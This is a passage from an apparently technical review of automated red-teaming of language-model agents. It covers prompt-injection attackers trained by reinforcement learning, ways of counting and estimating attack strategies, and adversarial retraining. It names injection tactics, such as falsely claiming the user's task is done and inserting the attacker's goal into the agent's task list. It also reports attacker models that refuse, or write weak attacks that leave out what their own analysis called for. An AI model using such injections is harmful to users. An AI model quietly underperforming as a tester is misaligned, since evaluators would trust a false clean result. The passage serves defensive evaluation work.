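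They also repaired the Qwen model by training it on attacks from the archive. In a new search, the number of problems with a successful edit fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the training run. The largest increase fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well, so the archive was useful here only as a record of what the search had tried.

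### Testing whether known strategies explain new attacks

To count strategies, a tester has to recognise when differently worded attacks use the same strategy. He et al. do this for prompt injections by building a dictionary of reusable parts.

1. A language model reads each successful attack and writes a record for every strategy it contains. The record has a short name, the relevant passage, and an explanation of how the passage redirects the agent, without details of the task.
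2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm finds 32 basic patterns that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate each explanation.
4. A language model names and describes each pattern, based on the explanations that best match it. The system then merges near-duplicates.

The third step minimises

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + *α* × (sum of the absolute values in Γ)

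*X* contains the explanations, *D* the patterns, and Γ the weights that combine them. The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises using many patterns at once. In one pattern, the attack pretends that the current task is finished and then gives new instructions. In another, it presents the attacker's goal as an entry in the agent's list of tasks. An attack can use both patterns, but an ordinary grid would have to put it in one cell.

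Researchers can then test the dictionary on attacks that were not used to build it. The system extracts the strategies from a new attack, picks the five patterns that best match each strategy, and gives them to a second language model, the grader. The grader breaks each strategy into components, giving critical ones a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1. It divides the weight of the components that the patterns explain by the total weight and converts the result to a rating from 1 to 5, deducting a point if a critical component is unexplained. The system rescales the ratings to a range of 0 to 1 and averages them over the strategies in the attack to get the Explainability Score.

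Suppose a strategy has two critical components and one minor one. If the patterns explain both critical components but not the minor one, the fraction is 4/5, the rating is 3 and the score is 0.5. If they miss only one critical component, the fraction is 3/5 but the score is 0. An average score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean the dictionary explains 60% of the content of the attacks.

He and colleagues used the score to compare three attackers trained by reinforcement learning. RL-Hammer and PISmith, the prompt-injection attackers described earlier, can earn rewards for varied wording or word choice. The third, PIPETTE-Red, also gets a coverage reward:

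coverage reward = success × (1 − Explainability Score)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so the attacker gets no reward for strange text that doesn't work. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't earn the reward by reusing one.

To compare the attackers, the researchers built a dictionary for each one every 25 steps from everything it had found so far. They scored these dictionaries on ChatInject, a set of attacks that imitate the formatting of chat messages. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or declined after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60 and 0.77, respectively. Counting successes would have led to a different conclusion, since PISmith had succeeded on 69% of the training tasks against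 Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer on only 33%.

A loss of strategies can't explain the decline in PISmith's score, because each dictionary drew on all of PISmith's earlier successes. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the later dictionaries. With only 32 patterns available, many versions of one strategy could crowd out rarer ones. The score therefore depends on both what the attacker found and how the dictionary represents it.

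PIPETTE-Red's lead may also come partly from its training schedule, since it trained on 12 tasks per step and the others on four. ChatInject is only one family of attacks, so a dictionary that explains it well could still miss many others. But the lead probably doesn't come from fooling the grader, because the test attacks came from elsewhere. Agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also resisted new attacks better, which is what greater coverage should produce.

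The extractor is a very small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the grader is a larger one, Qwen3-14B. If the extractor describes two different strategies in the same general terms, the dictionary will treat them as one. He and colleagues have not checked the grader against human labels. A tester who wants to use the score should have people label a sample of attacks and compare their labels with the grader's.

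### Estimating what remains unseen

A strategy count doesn't show how much is missing, but the number of rare strategies gives a clue. Suppose a tester draws 500 successes independently from one attacker and labels each with its strategy. If 10 strategies appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

share of successes in unseen strategies ≈ strategies seen once / successes = 10/500 = 2%

So the attacker's next success has about a 2% chance of using a strategy that the tester hasn't seen. The tester can see why by removing one of the 500 successes at random and checking whether its strategy appears among the other 499. It will be missing only if the removed success is one of the 10 whose strategy appeared once, which happens 2% of the time.

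The share of successes in unseen strategies is different from the number of unseen strategies. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied methods that ecologists use for counting species to software testing, including one for the missing number. If *f*₁ strategies appear once and *f*₂ appear twice among *n* successes, then

unseen strategies ≈ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

With 10 strategies seen once and five seen twice, the formula gives about 10 unseen strategies. If the tester has found 40 strategies in total, those are roughly 80% of the attacker's strategies but account for 98% of its successes. The formula tends to give a lower bound, so the true number may be higher.

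A strategy seen only once has barely been tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing approach to cases with too few examples as well as those with none. In this example, strategies seen exactly once account for an estimated 2 × 5/500 = 2% of successes. Adding the estimated 2% for unseen strategies gives 4% for strategies the tester has seen at most once.

These estimates are unreliable in small samples. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example with 15 answers from a language model. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimate is 3/15 = 20%. That is close to the 21% assumed in the example, but if one more or one fewer meaning had appeared once, the estimate would have been 27% or 13%. Their proposed correction only changes the estimate to 20.4% in this example.

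When attacks combine strategies, the estimate should count the attacks that contain a strategy seen only once, rather than the strategies themselves. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example from software testing in which one unusual test reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code. This raises the ordinary estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. When the paper instead counts tests that contain anything seen only once, the estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Similarly, if the 10 rare strategies were spread across only six attacks, the estimate would be 6/500, or 1.2%.

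The time since the last discovery is an unreliable guide to when to stop testing. Böhme found this when testing an image-processing program with a fuzzer, which generates large numbers of inputs automatically. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new path through the program 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, which made the search look less complete. But the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path had fallen about ninefold, from 7 in a million to 0.8 in a million.

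If the attacker never succeeds, there are no strategies to count, but the tester can still limit the failure rate. If each trial causes a failure with probability *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 failures. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises to about 0.125%.

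The 3,000 trials must also be independent. If they consist of 100 goals tried 30 times each, and the target either always fails on a goal or never does, the repeats add no information. The tester then has only 100 independent trials, and the bound on the share of goals that cause failures is 3%.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

The 3/*n* bound doesn't account for how close each request came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this as the probability that each request produces a harmful reply, then use the results to predict how high the largest probability will be among many more requests.

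They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities often follows a power law. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability exceeded by one request in *n*, then

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They fit *C* and *k* to the ten riskiest requests in the test. For example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.75. If the pattern continues, one request in 10,000 has at least a 0.56% chance, and one in 100,000 has at least a 2.1% chance. A test of 1,000 requests might well produce no failure, but the forecast is that a larger set will contain riskier requests.

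Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which requires grey-box access. A smaller test used sampled replies. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would cause a failure more than half the time.

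The forecasts can also help a tester choose an attacker. In one experiment, the budget allowed either many requests from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

### When the attacker adapts or changes

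Good-Turing estimates and the 3/*n* bound require independent trials from a fixed source. An adaptive search breaks this condition because it uses each result to choose the next attempt.

Suppose a search discovers ten new strategies and makes five copies of each. No strategy appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero, even though the copies provide no information about what else might work. If an attacker is instead rewarded for never repeating itself, every strategy appears once and the estimate is 100%. An archive that keeps one attack per strategy also gives 100%, so a tester can't get a useful estimate from the archive alone.

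The 3/*n* bound does not hold because a search can become more effective as it goes. It might find nothing in 3,000 attempts while it learns which replies are close to a failure, then find a failure on the next attempt. The early attempts therefore put no limit on how often later ones find failures.

Ten minutes into one of Böhme's software tests, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the search had adapted to its earlier discoveries. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the risk in adaptive searches. A tester who relies on them might need to run the search orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

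A tester can restore independence by freezing the attacker after its search or training, turning off any memory, and drawing new attacks from it at random. The estimates then apply to that frozen attacker. If it has narrowed to one strategy, 500 successes may include no rare strategies, and the Good-Turing estimate will be zero. A low estimate can therefore result from either mode collapse or thorough testing.

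Neither estimate limits what a different attacker would find. In Google's calendar tests of Gemini 2.5, for example, more trials with beam search could have tightened the bound on beam search's success rate without revealing that TAP's best injection nearly always worked.

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have the same limitation. They assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers that don't adapt. If a new attacker writes requests unlike any in the test, the old attacker's ten riskiest requests may not predict how often the new one will succeed.

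## Training the target on the failures found

Developers look for failures mainly so that they can fix them. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training the target on attacks that have succeeded against it. The work runs in a cycle:

1. Attack the current target on a set of training tasks.
2. Collect every attack that succeeds, along with its task.
3. Retrain the target on the collected attacks, mixed with ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.
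4. Attack the retrained target to see what still works, and start again.

If the attacker is also being trained, the developer collects successful attacks from the whole training run. The collection includes strategies the attacker tried early and later dropped, though perhaps only a few examples of each.

For a jailbreak, the right response is usually a refusal, so the developer can pair each attack with one. Prompt injection is harder, because a target that refuses to continue has failed the user. It has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the document. One way to teach this is supervised fine-tuning. The developer records what the target does when the document is clean, then trains it to do the same when the document contains an injection. The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the target acts freely and receives

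reward = (user's task done) × (1 − attacker's task done)

Each term is 1 or 0, so the target earns the reward only by finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Most methods use the same procedure in every round, but *ReSI* (2026) chooses the attack sources, the mix of data and the training method separately for each round.

In an early example of the cycle, from 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 Rainbow Teaming archives against Llama 2 7B, for a total of 1,500 attacks. They trained the model to refuse the attacks in 12 archives and tested it on the 300 attacks in the other three. The attack success rate, with GPT-4 as judge, fell from 92% to 0.3%, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The team then ran the search again on the retrained model, and 39% of the attacks in the new archive succeeded.

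The 0.3% measures the retrained model's resistance to attacks found on the old model, and the 39% measures how well a new search does against the retrained model. Retraining clearly helped, but a developer who had measured only the first would have thought the problem almost solved.

### Whether more successes make a safer model

The attacker with the highest success rate seems the most useful for this cycle, since it supplies the most failures for the target to learn from. He and colleagues tested this assumption with RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two trained prompt-injection attackers described earlier. They trained each attacker for 250 steps on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a set of multi-step jobs for agents.

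PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and supplied 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and supplied 4,282. The two were close on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith succeeded on 27.32% of tasks and supplied 1,783 attacks, and RL-Hammer succeeded on 25.18% and supplied 1,671.

The team retrained both targets on each set, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. They then tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed set of attacks, TAP could make up to 250 attempts per task, and the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues up to 248. Code checked whether the agent had carried out the planted task, so a judge model's errors could not affect the count.

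The table gives the ASR of the most successful attack, with the number of tasks out of 40 in brackets. It also includes PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that earns a reward for covering new strategies.

| Target and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
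| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the less robust model in three of the four settings. The exception was supervised training on Qwen3-4B, where it produced the more robust model by one task. PISmith had broken twice as many training tasks on Qwen3-4B, so a higher success rate in training doesn't guarantee a safer model.

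These results don't show that PISmith's attacks were worse training data. The only large gap is 19 tasks versus 11, and the others are one or two tasks. If two equally robust models each faced 40 independent tasks, a gap of at least eight would appear about one time in ten. The team also chose 40 tasks on which a fixed attack had succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes them a hard test, but the rates are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole.

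Before any retraining, TAP succeeded against Llama on three of the 40 tasks and the evolutionary search on seven. After reinforcement learning on either set, the best attack succeeded on 10 or 11. Either that attack was ChatInject, or the retrained model was more vulnerable to search than the original.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith kept applying a few strategies to more tasks, which would produce more attacks but teach the target nothing new. But the two attack sets also differ in size, in the tasks they cover and in how the attackers sampled. RL-Hammer generated 32 attacks per task at each step, and PISmith generated 16. They acknowledge that they have not shown narrow coverage to be the only cause. A cleaner test would draw the same number of attacks on the same tasks and vary only the number of strategies.

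### What the coverage reward adds

Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the most robust model in every setting. However, PIPETTE-Red also broke the most training tasks (70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama) and supplied the largest sets of attacks (8,299 and 2,112). The results are therefore also consistent with the view that more successful attacks make a safer model.

The comparison with PISmith on Qwen3-4B helps separate the two explanations. Both attackers succeeded on about 390 of the 560 tasks, and PIPETTE-Red supplied only 16% more attacks. After reinforcement learning, the best test attack succeeded on 8 tasks against the target trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, compared with 19 against the target trained on PISmith's. After supervised training, the counts were one and five. The small difference in quantity is unlikely to explain these gaps, which suggests that PIPETTE-Red's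 attacks were more useful for training.

It is less clear whether the coverage reward made them more instructive. PIPETTE-Red trained on more tasks per step, so it saw each task about five times on average, while the others saw each about twice. This extra training on each task might have produced more varied attacks even without the reward. A run with the reward switched off would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

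Its ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, covers only the new way of training the target, PIPETTE-Blue. This method adds two things to reinforcement learning. The target learns to check, before each action, whether the latest document contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. It also gets a reward for each token:

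token reward = log [*P*(token | told to ignore the injection) / *P*(token | told to follow it)]

If the target would write a word with probability 0.6 after the first hint and 0.2 after the second, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is about −1.1. The developer can give these hints during training because it planted the injection and knows where it is, but the target won't have them once it is deployed.

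The ablation uses Qwen3-4B and the same PIPETTE-Red attacks throughout. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured with ChatInject on 420 tasks, and the last column gives results on 97 ordinary tasks with no attack.

| Training | ASR | User's task done despite the attack | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
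| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token reward | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Reinforcement learning on the collected attacks accounted for nearly all of the reduction in ASR. The additions mostly helped the target keep working, although the differences in the last column are only a few tasks.

### The effect on ordinary usefulness

In most of these experiments, the retrained target completed fewer ordinary tasks, which makes any fall in ASR less meaningful. An agent that stops whenever a document contains an instruction is safe from injection, for example, but it is of little use. The table gives the share of the 97 ordinary tasks that each retrained model completed. Before retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% and Llama 40.2%.

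| Target and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

In all six pairings, supervised training gave a lower ASR than reinforcement learning but hurt performance on ordinary tasks more. On RL-Hammer's attacks, it reduced Llama's best-attack ASR to 15%, but the model completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before, so some of its apparent safety may come from completing fewer tasks of any kind.

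He and colleagues offer a likely reason for each loss. Supervised training shows the target a correct sequence of actions but gives it no feedback when it departs from that sequence. Reinforcement learning gives feedback, but only as one score for the whole run. A target that ignores the injection but stops too early gets zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker, although the two mistakes need opposite corrections.

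PIPETTE-Blue avoided the loss, with Qwen3-4B completing 64.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama 41.2%. The full system also made models more resistant to evolutionary search. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the search succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks before retraining and 10% afterwards. On Qwen3.6-27B, the search's success rate fell from 70% to 5%, but the share of users' tasks completed under that attack also fell, from 97.5% to 90%.

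### Variety or quantity

Other studies come closer to varying the diversity of the training attacks while keeping their number fixed. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trained six copies of Gemma 2B, each on 1,024 prompts from a different attacker, and tested every copy against every attacker. The paper's own attacker used generative flow network training, which aims to make the probability of writing each attack proportional to its score. If one attack scores 0.8 and another 0.4, the attacker should write the first twice as often, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might drop the second.

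The copy trained on this attacker's prompts resisted the other trained attackers best, and none of the other copies could resist this attacker's prompts. But some of the other attackers were extreme cases. One had written almost the same prompt 1,024 times, and another had found no prompt that worked on Gemma. The experiment shows that nearly identical prompts make poor training data, but it doesn't show how much variety a developer needs.

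*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces S-GFN, a more stable version of a standard flow-network attacker, GFN. Each attacker succeeded on about 93% of 1,024 attempts against a small Qwen model, but grouping the successes by embedding gave about 18 distinct attacks for GFN and 134 for S-GFN. The researchers then trained one copy of the target to refuse GFN's prompts and another to refuse S-GFN's. S-GFN's attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the copy trained on GFN's prompts, while GFN's succeeded only 0.03% of the time against the copy trained on S-GFN's.

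The more varied set therefore covered the narrower one, but not vice versa. The success rates of the seven other attackers in the study, though, differed by less than three percentage points between the two copies. Rainbow Teaming's success rate, for example, fell from 66% to 0.3% on one copy and 0.2% on the other. Most of these attackers were too weak against either copy to reveal a difference.

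*TRIDENT* (2025) isolates the effect of attack tactics more directly. It disguised the same harmful instructions with a past-tense rewording, an automatic rewriting method called ReNeLLM, or a mixture of tactics. Llama 3.1 8B became safest after training on the mixture. This supports training on varied tactics, unless the mixture also contained stronger ones.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reached a different conclusion after training models on controlled subsets with 1 to 6 topics and 1 to 12 attack styles. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect.

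Both results could be right, since variety helps only if the target sees enough examples of each strategy. Suppose it needs 50 examples to learn to resist a strategy, and attackers use ten strategies. With 500 examples of one strategy, it learns to resist only that one. With 50 examples of each, it learns to resist all ten, but with 25 of each, it learns to resist none. Different styles can also use the same strategy. *TRIDENT* found that training on some tactics helped against similar ones the target had not seen, so a twelfth style may add little if it exploits the same weakness as the first.

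Two further studies are harder to interpret. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) added attacks from PAIR and two other methods to 63,000 examples from a single source. The target then resisted TAP and ReNeLLM better, although neither was in the training data. The added attacks also made the training set larger, but the study got strong results from only 500 examples, so size seems the less likely explanation. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more varied training data consistently improved the detection of scheming but had little effect on detecting some other kinds of failure, or made it worse. It studied guard models, which classify text instead of answering users, so it is only indirect evidence about targets.

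A developer can be fairly confident that thousands of versions of one attack make a poor training set. But if the set already contains many strategies, the evidence doesn't yet support giving up quantity for more variety.

### Later rounds

He and colleagues went through the cycle only once, so they could not find weaknesses that first appear in the retrained target. A second round may also be hard to start, because an attacker with its original weights may succeed against the retrained target too rarely to learn.

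Wallace and colleagues avoid this by training the attacker and the target together, so that the two stay roughly equal in strength. During training, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. In a controlled comparison, they trained targets against this kind of attacker and against frozen language models, some of which could test their attacks on the target first. Targets trained against the attacker that kept learning improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

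Tava's experiments showed that an attacker's range of attacks can narrow even while its target is learning. OpenAI's early attackers also often settled on a few strategies when trained against a single target, which is one reason GPT-Red was trained against many. When the team trained an attacker against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, so the attacker had not relied on one strategy for all of them.

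### One attacker for training, another for the test

Retraining needs thousands of successful attacks, and a search that starts again on every task takes many runs to find them. At 250 attempts per task, TAP could take up to 140,000 runs to cover the 560 AgentDyn tasks, though it finishes early on easy ones. It would yield at most 560 attacks because it stops at its first success on each task. By comparison, PISmith generated 16,000 attacks during its training on Qwen3-4B, and 7,132 of them went into the training set.

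Testing a retrained target requires fewer successful attacks than training it does, because one success is enough to show that a weakness remains. Search can also adapt to the retrained target without any training of its own. The two searches needed at most 19,920 runs to test a model on the 40 AgentDojo tasks. Testing all 420 tasks could have taken 209,160 runs per model, so He and colleagues used a subset.

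A second reason to change attackers is that a target learns to resist whatever its training attacks have in common, including stylistic features unrelated to any weakness. It then also resists new attacks from the same source, because they share those features. *AutoRed* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 AutoRed attacks and reported a large improvement on its own test set, which it attributed to the similar style of the prompts.

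Kwon and colleagues' results show how misleading it can be to test a retrained target with the same attacker used in its training. S-GFN succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original target. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining, by number of attempts.

| Source of the training attacks | ASR of the same attacker | ASR of S-GFN |
|---|---|---|
| GFN | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1, a trained attacker | 0.3% | 56.3% |
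| Rainbow Teaming | 1.8% | 83.2% |

Judged by Rainbow Teaming alone, the last copy looks almost completely fixed. Against S-GFN, it is only slightly safer than the original.

Using different attacks is not enough if the list of attacks is fixed. Against SecOPD, an earlier defence for Qwen3.6-27B, five fixed attacks each succeeded on at most six of 420 tasks, but the evolutionary search then succeeded on 12 of 40. Unlike a fixed list, a search can abandon approaches that the target has learned to resist.

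OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 varied some of these conditions, but not all at once. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area and every agentic coding task from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, fewer than 4% succeeded.

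These tests used new tasks and stronger attacks, but the attacks still came from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training data. Another test used attacks from a different source, the contest's human participants, and none worked once the researchers had corrected a grading error. However, the participants had written those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

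## When a clean result from AI adversaries can be trusted

GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 may mean that the target has few weaknesses left, or only that this attacker can't find them.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the choice of attacker made a large difference. Three versions of Gemini Flash attacked the newer Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each, and never succeeded. By the 3/*n* bound, at most about 3% of similar scenarios were vulnerable to those attackers. But when Gemini 4 Argon attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

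### Five explanations for a clean result

Each possible explanation for a clean result predicts something that a tester can check.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is too weak | Give the same goals to a stronger attacker | The stronger attacker does better on this target and on others |
| The attacker declines to attack | Read what the attacker wrote, and run it on a target with known weaknesses | It refuses, drifts from the goal or writes feeble attacks, even against the easy target |
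| The attacker shares the target's blind spots | Use an equally capable attacker from another model family, or a search without a language model | The new attacker does better on this target but not on others |
| The judge misses failures | Have people read replies that the judge marked harmless | Some of those replies are failures |
| The target is sound | Run the whole pipeline on copies of the target with planted flaws | The pipeline finds most of the planted flaws, and the other tests turn up nothing |

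A good first check is to read the stored records, because this takes no new runs of the target and may show that some attacks never took place. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models a total of 400 times against one vulnerable system. An earlier draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, but those "refusals" were errors from an overloaded interface. A tester should therefore count errors, refusals and real attempts separately.

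Checking the judge takes more than reading a small random sample of replies. Suppose a pipeline collects 14,000 replies, the judge marks them all harmless, and people find no failures in a random sample of 300. The 3/*n* bound is 1%, which allows for up to 140 missed failures. People should therefore also read the replies that the judge scored as closest to a failure.

### How much the attacker model matters

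In each of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, an agent uses tools on a user's behalf, for example to book a tutor. The attacker controls part of what one tool returns and tries to get the agent to make an unrelated tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading. These calls are harmless, so the agent can't resist just by recognising a dangerous action. Sixteen copies of the attacker model work on each scenario in eight teams, sharing notes and their best attempts. Code then checks the agent's call. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) by scenario within 150 attempts.

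| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Argon was the best attacker against all seven targets in the study, three of which came from other developers, so its advantage looks like general strength. The three Flash models hardly differed, so a tester who upgraded from Gemini 3.6 Flash to 3.7 would have seen almost no change and might have wrongly concluded that a stronger attacker would not help.

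The attacker's memory mattered as well. Each team starts with a strategy from a library. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked itself, it succeeded in 9% of scenarios with an empty library and 27% with one prepared in advance. It reached 39% when the library started empty but grew with each success. For Argon attacking the same target, the three figures were 65%, 66% and 95%. (Google had turned off the separate defences that normally surround its models, so none of these rates describes its products.)

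Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied the same effect in more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first fine-tuned the attackers to stop them refusing, so that a refusal could not pass for weakness. Success then depended largely on the gap in general ability, measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, their median fit is

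ln[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = 1.73 × {ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)] − ln[*t* / (1 − *t*)]} − 0.79

ASR here is the share of goals that the best of four attack methods achieves in up to 25 attempts. The formula gives an ASR of 31% when the two models have equal scores. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 85%, it gives 5%. At that rate, a test with 20 independent goals would have a 36% chance of finding nothing.

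The curve is only a rough guide, since four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than it predicts. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill at hacking may predict attacking strength. Argon scored 87% on a hacking benchmark, and the four other attackers in this comparison scored between 22% and 54%. But GLM-5.3, which scored 54%, attacked no better than Kimi K3, which scored 32%, and five attackers are too few to establish a pattern.

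Both studies suggest using an attacker at least as capable as the target. When a developer tests its newest model, the only such attacker it has may be the model itself.

### How people compare with a search

People are another source of stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared their evolutionary search with the contestants in their competition on the 29 scenarios that both attacked, each combining an AgentDojo task with a particular model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 runs of the target. The contestants together succeeded on all 29, so the nine scenarios in which the search found nothing were also vulnerable.

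Individual contestants did not have such a clear advantage over the search. Of the three who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The comparison between the search and the whole group is uneven because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs, so restarts might have helped a lot. For example, if each new run had a 30% chance of breaking each of the nine missed scenarios, five more runs would be expected to break about 83% of them, raising the search's total to about 95%. Longer runs would probably help less, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. The comparison is also uneven because the contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

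Nasr and colleagues noticed no wholly new strategy among the search's attacks, only ones already in the research literature or online. They describe this as an impression rather than a systematic finding. If it is right, a clean result from this kind of search is evidence about known strategies but provides little evidence about unpublished ones.

Testing a model against old attacks written by people can't replace testing it against people who can adapt. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks saved from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, yet their own attacker broke Argon in a third of scenarios. The live comparison is from 2025 and used models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, so it doesn't settle whether people would still find more failures than an attacker as strong as Argon.

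### Attackers that decline

Safety training can make a model refuse to attack other models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B almost never succeeded against GPT-4.1 at first, but succeeded 71% to 79% of the time after reinforcement learning had overcome its refusals. The first result would have made GPT-4.1 look robust even though the attacker had made few real attempts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used the same weights for attacker and target. A Llama model refused to attack about 25% of the time, but Qwen models did not refuse.

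*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what goes wrong. In each comparison, one model served as target, critic and attacker, and only the division of work between sessions changed.

| Session that explains why an attack failed | Session that writes the next attack | ASR by tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 57.3% |
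| The target's own | Separate | 63.2% |
| The target's own | The target's own | 46.2% |

Explanations from the target's session were better, probably because the session still contained the reasoning and tool results from the failed attack. But when the same session was also used to write the next attack, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%.

Counting refusals would have missed part of the problem. In one setup with GPT-5.1, only 3.6% of tasks had a refusal when the target's session wrote the attacks, but success on openly harmful requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think the model wrote attacks that looked valid but left out what its own explanation had called for. A tester can check for this by giving the same explanation to another attacker and comparing the results.

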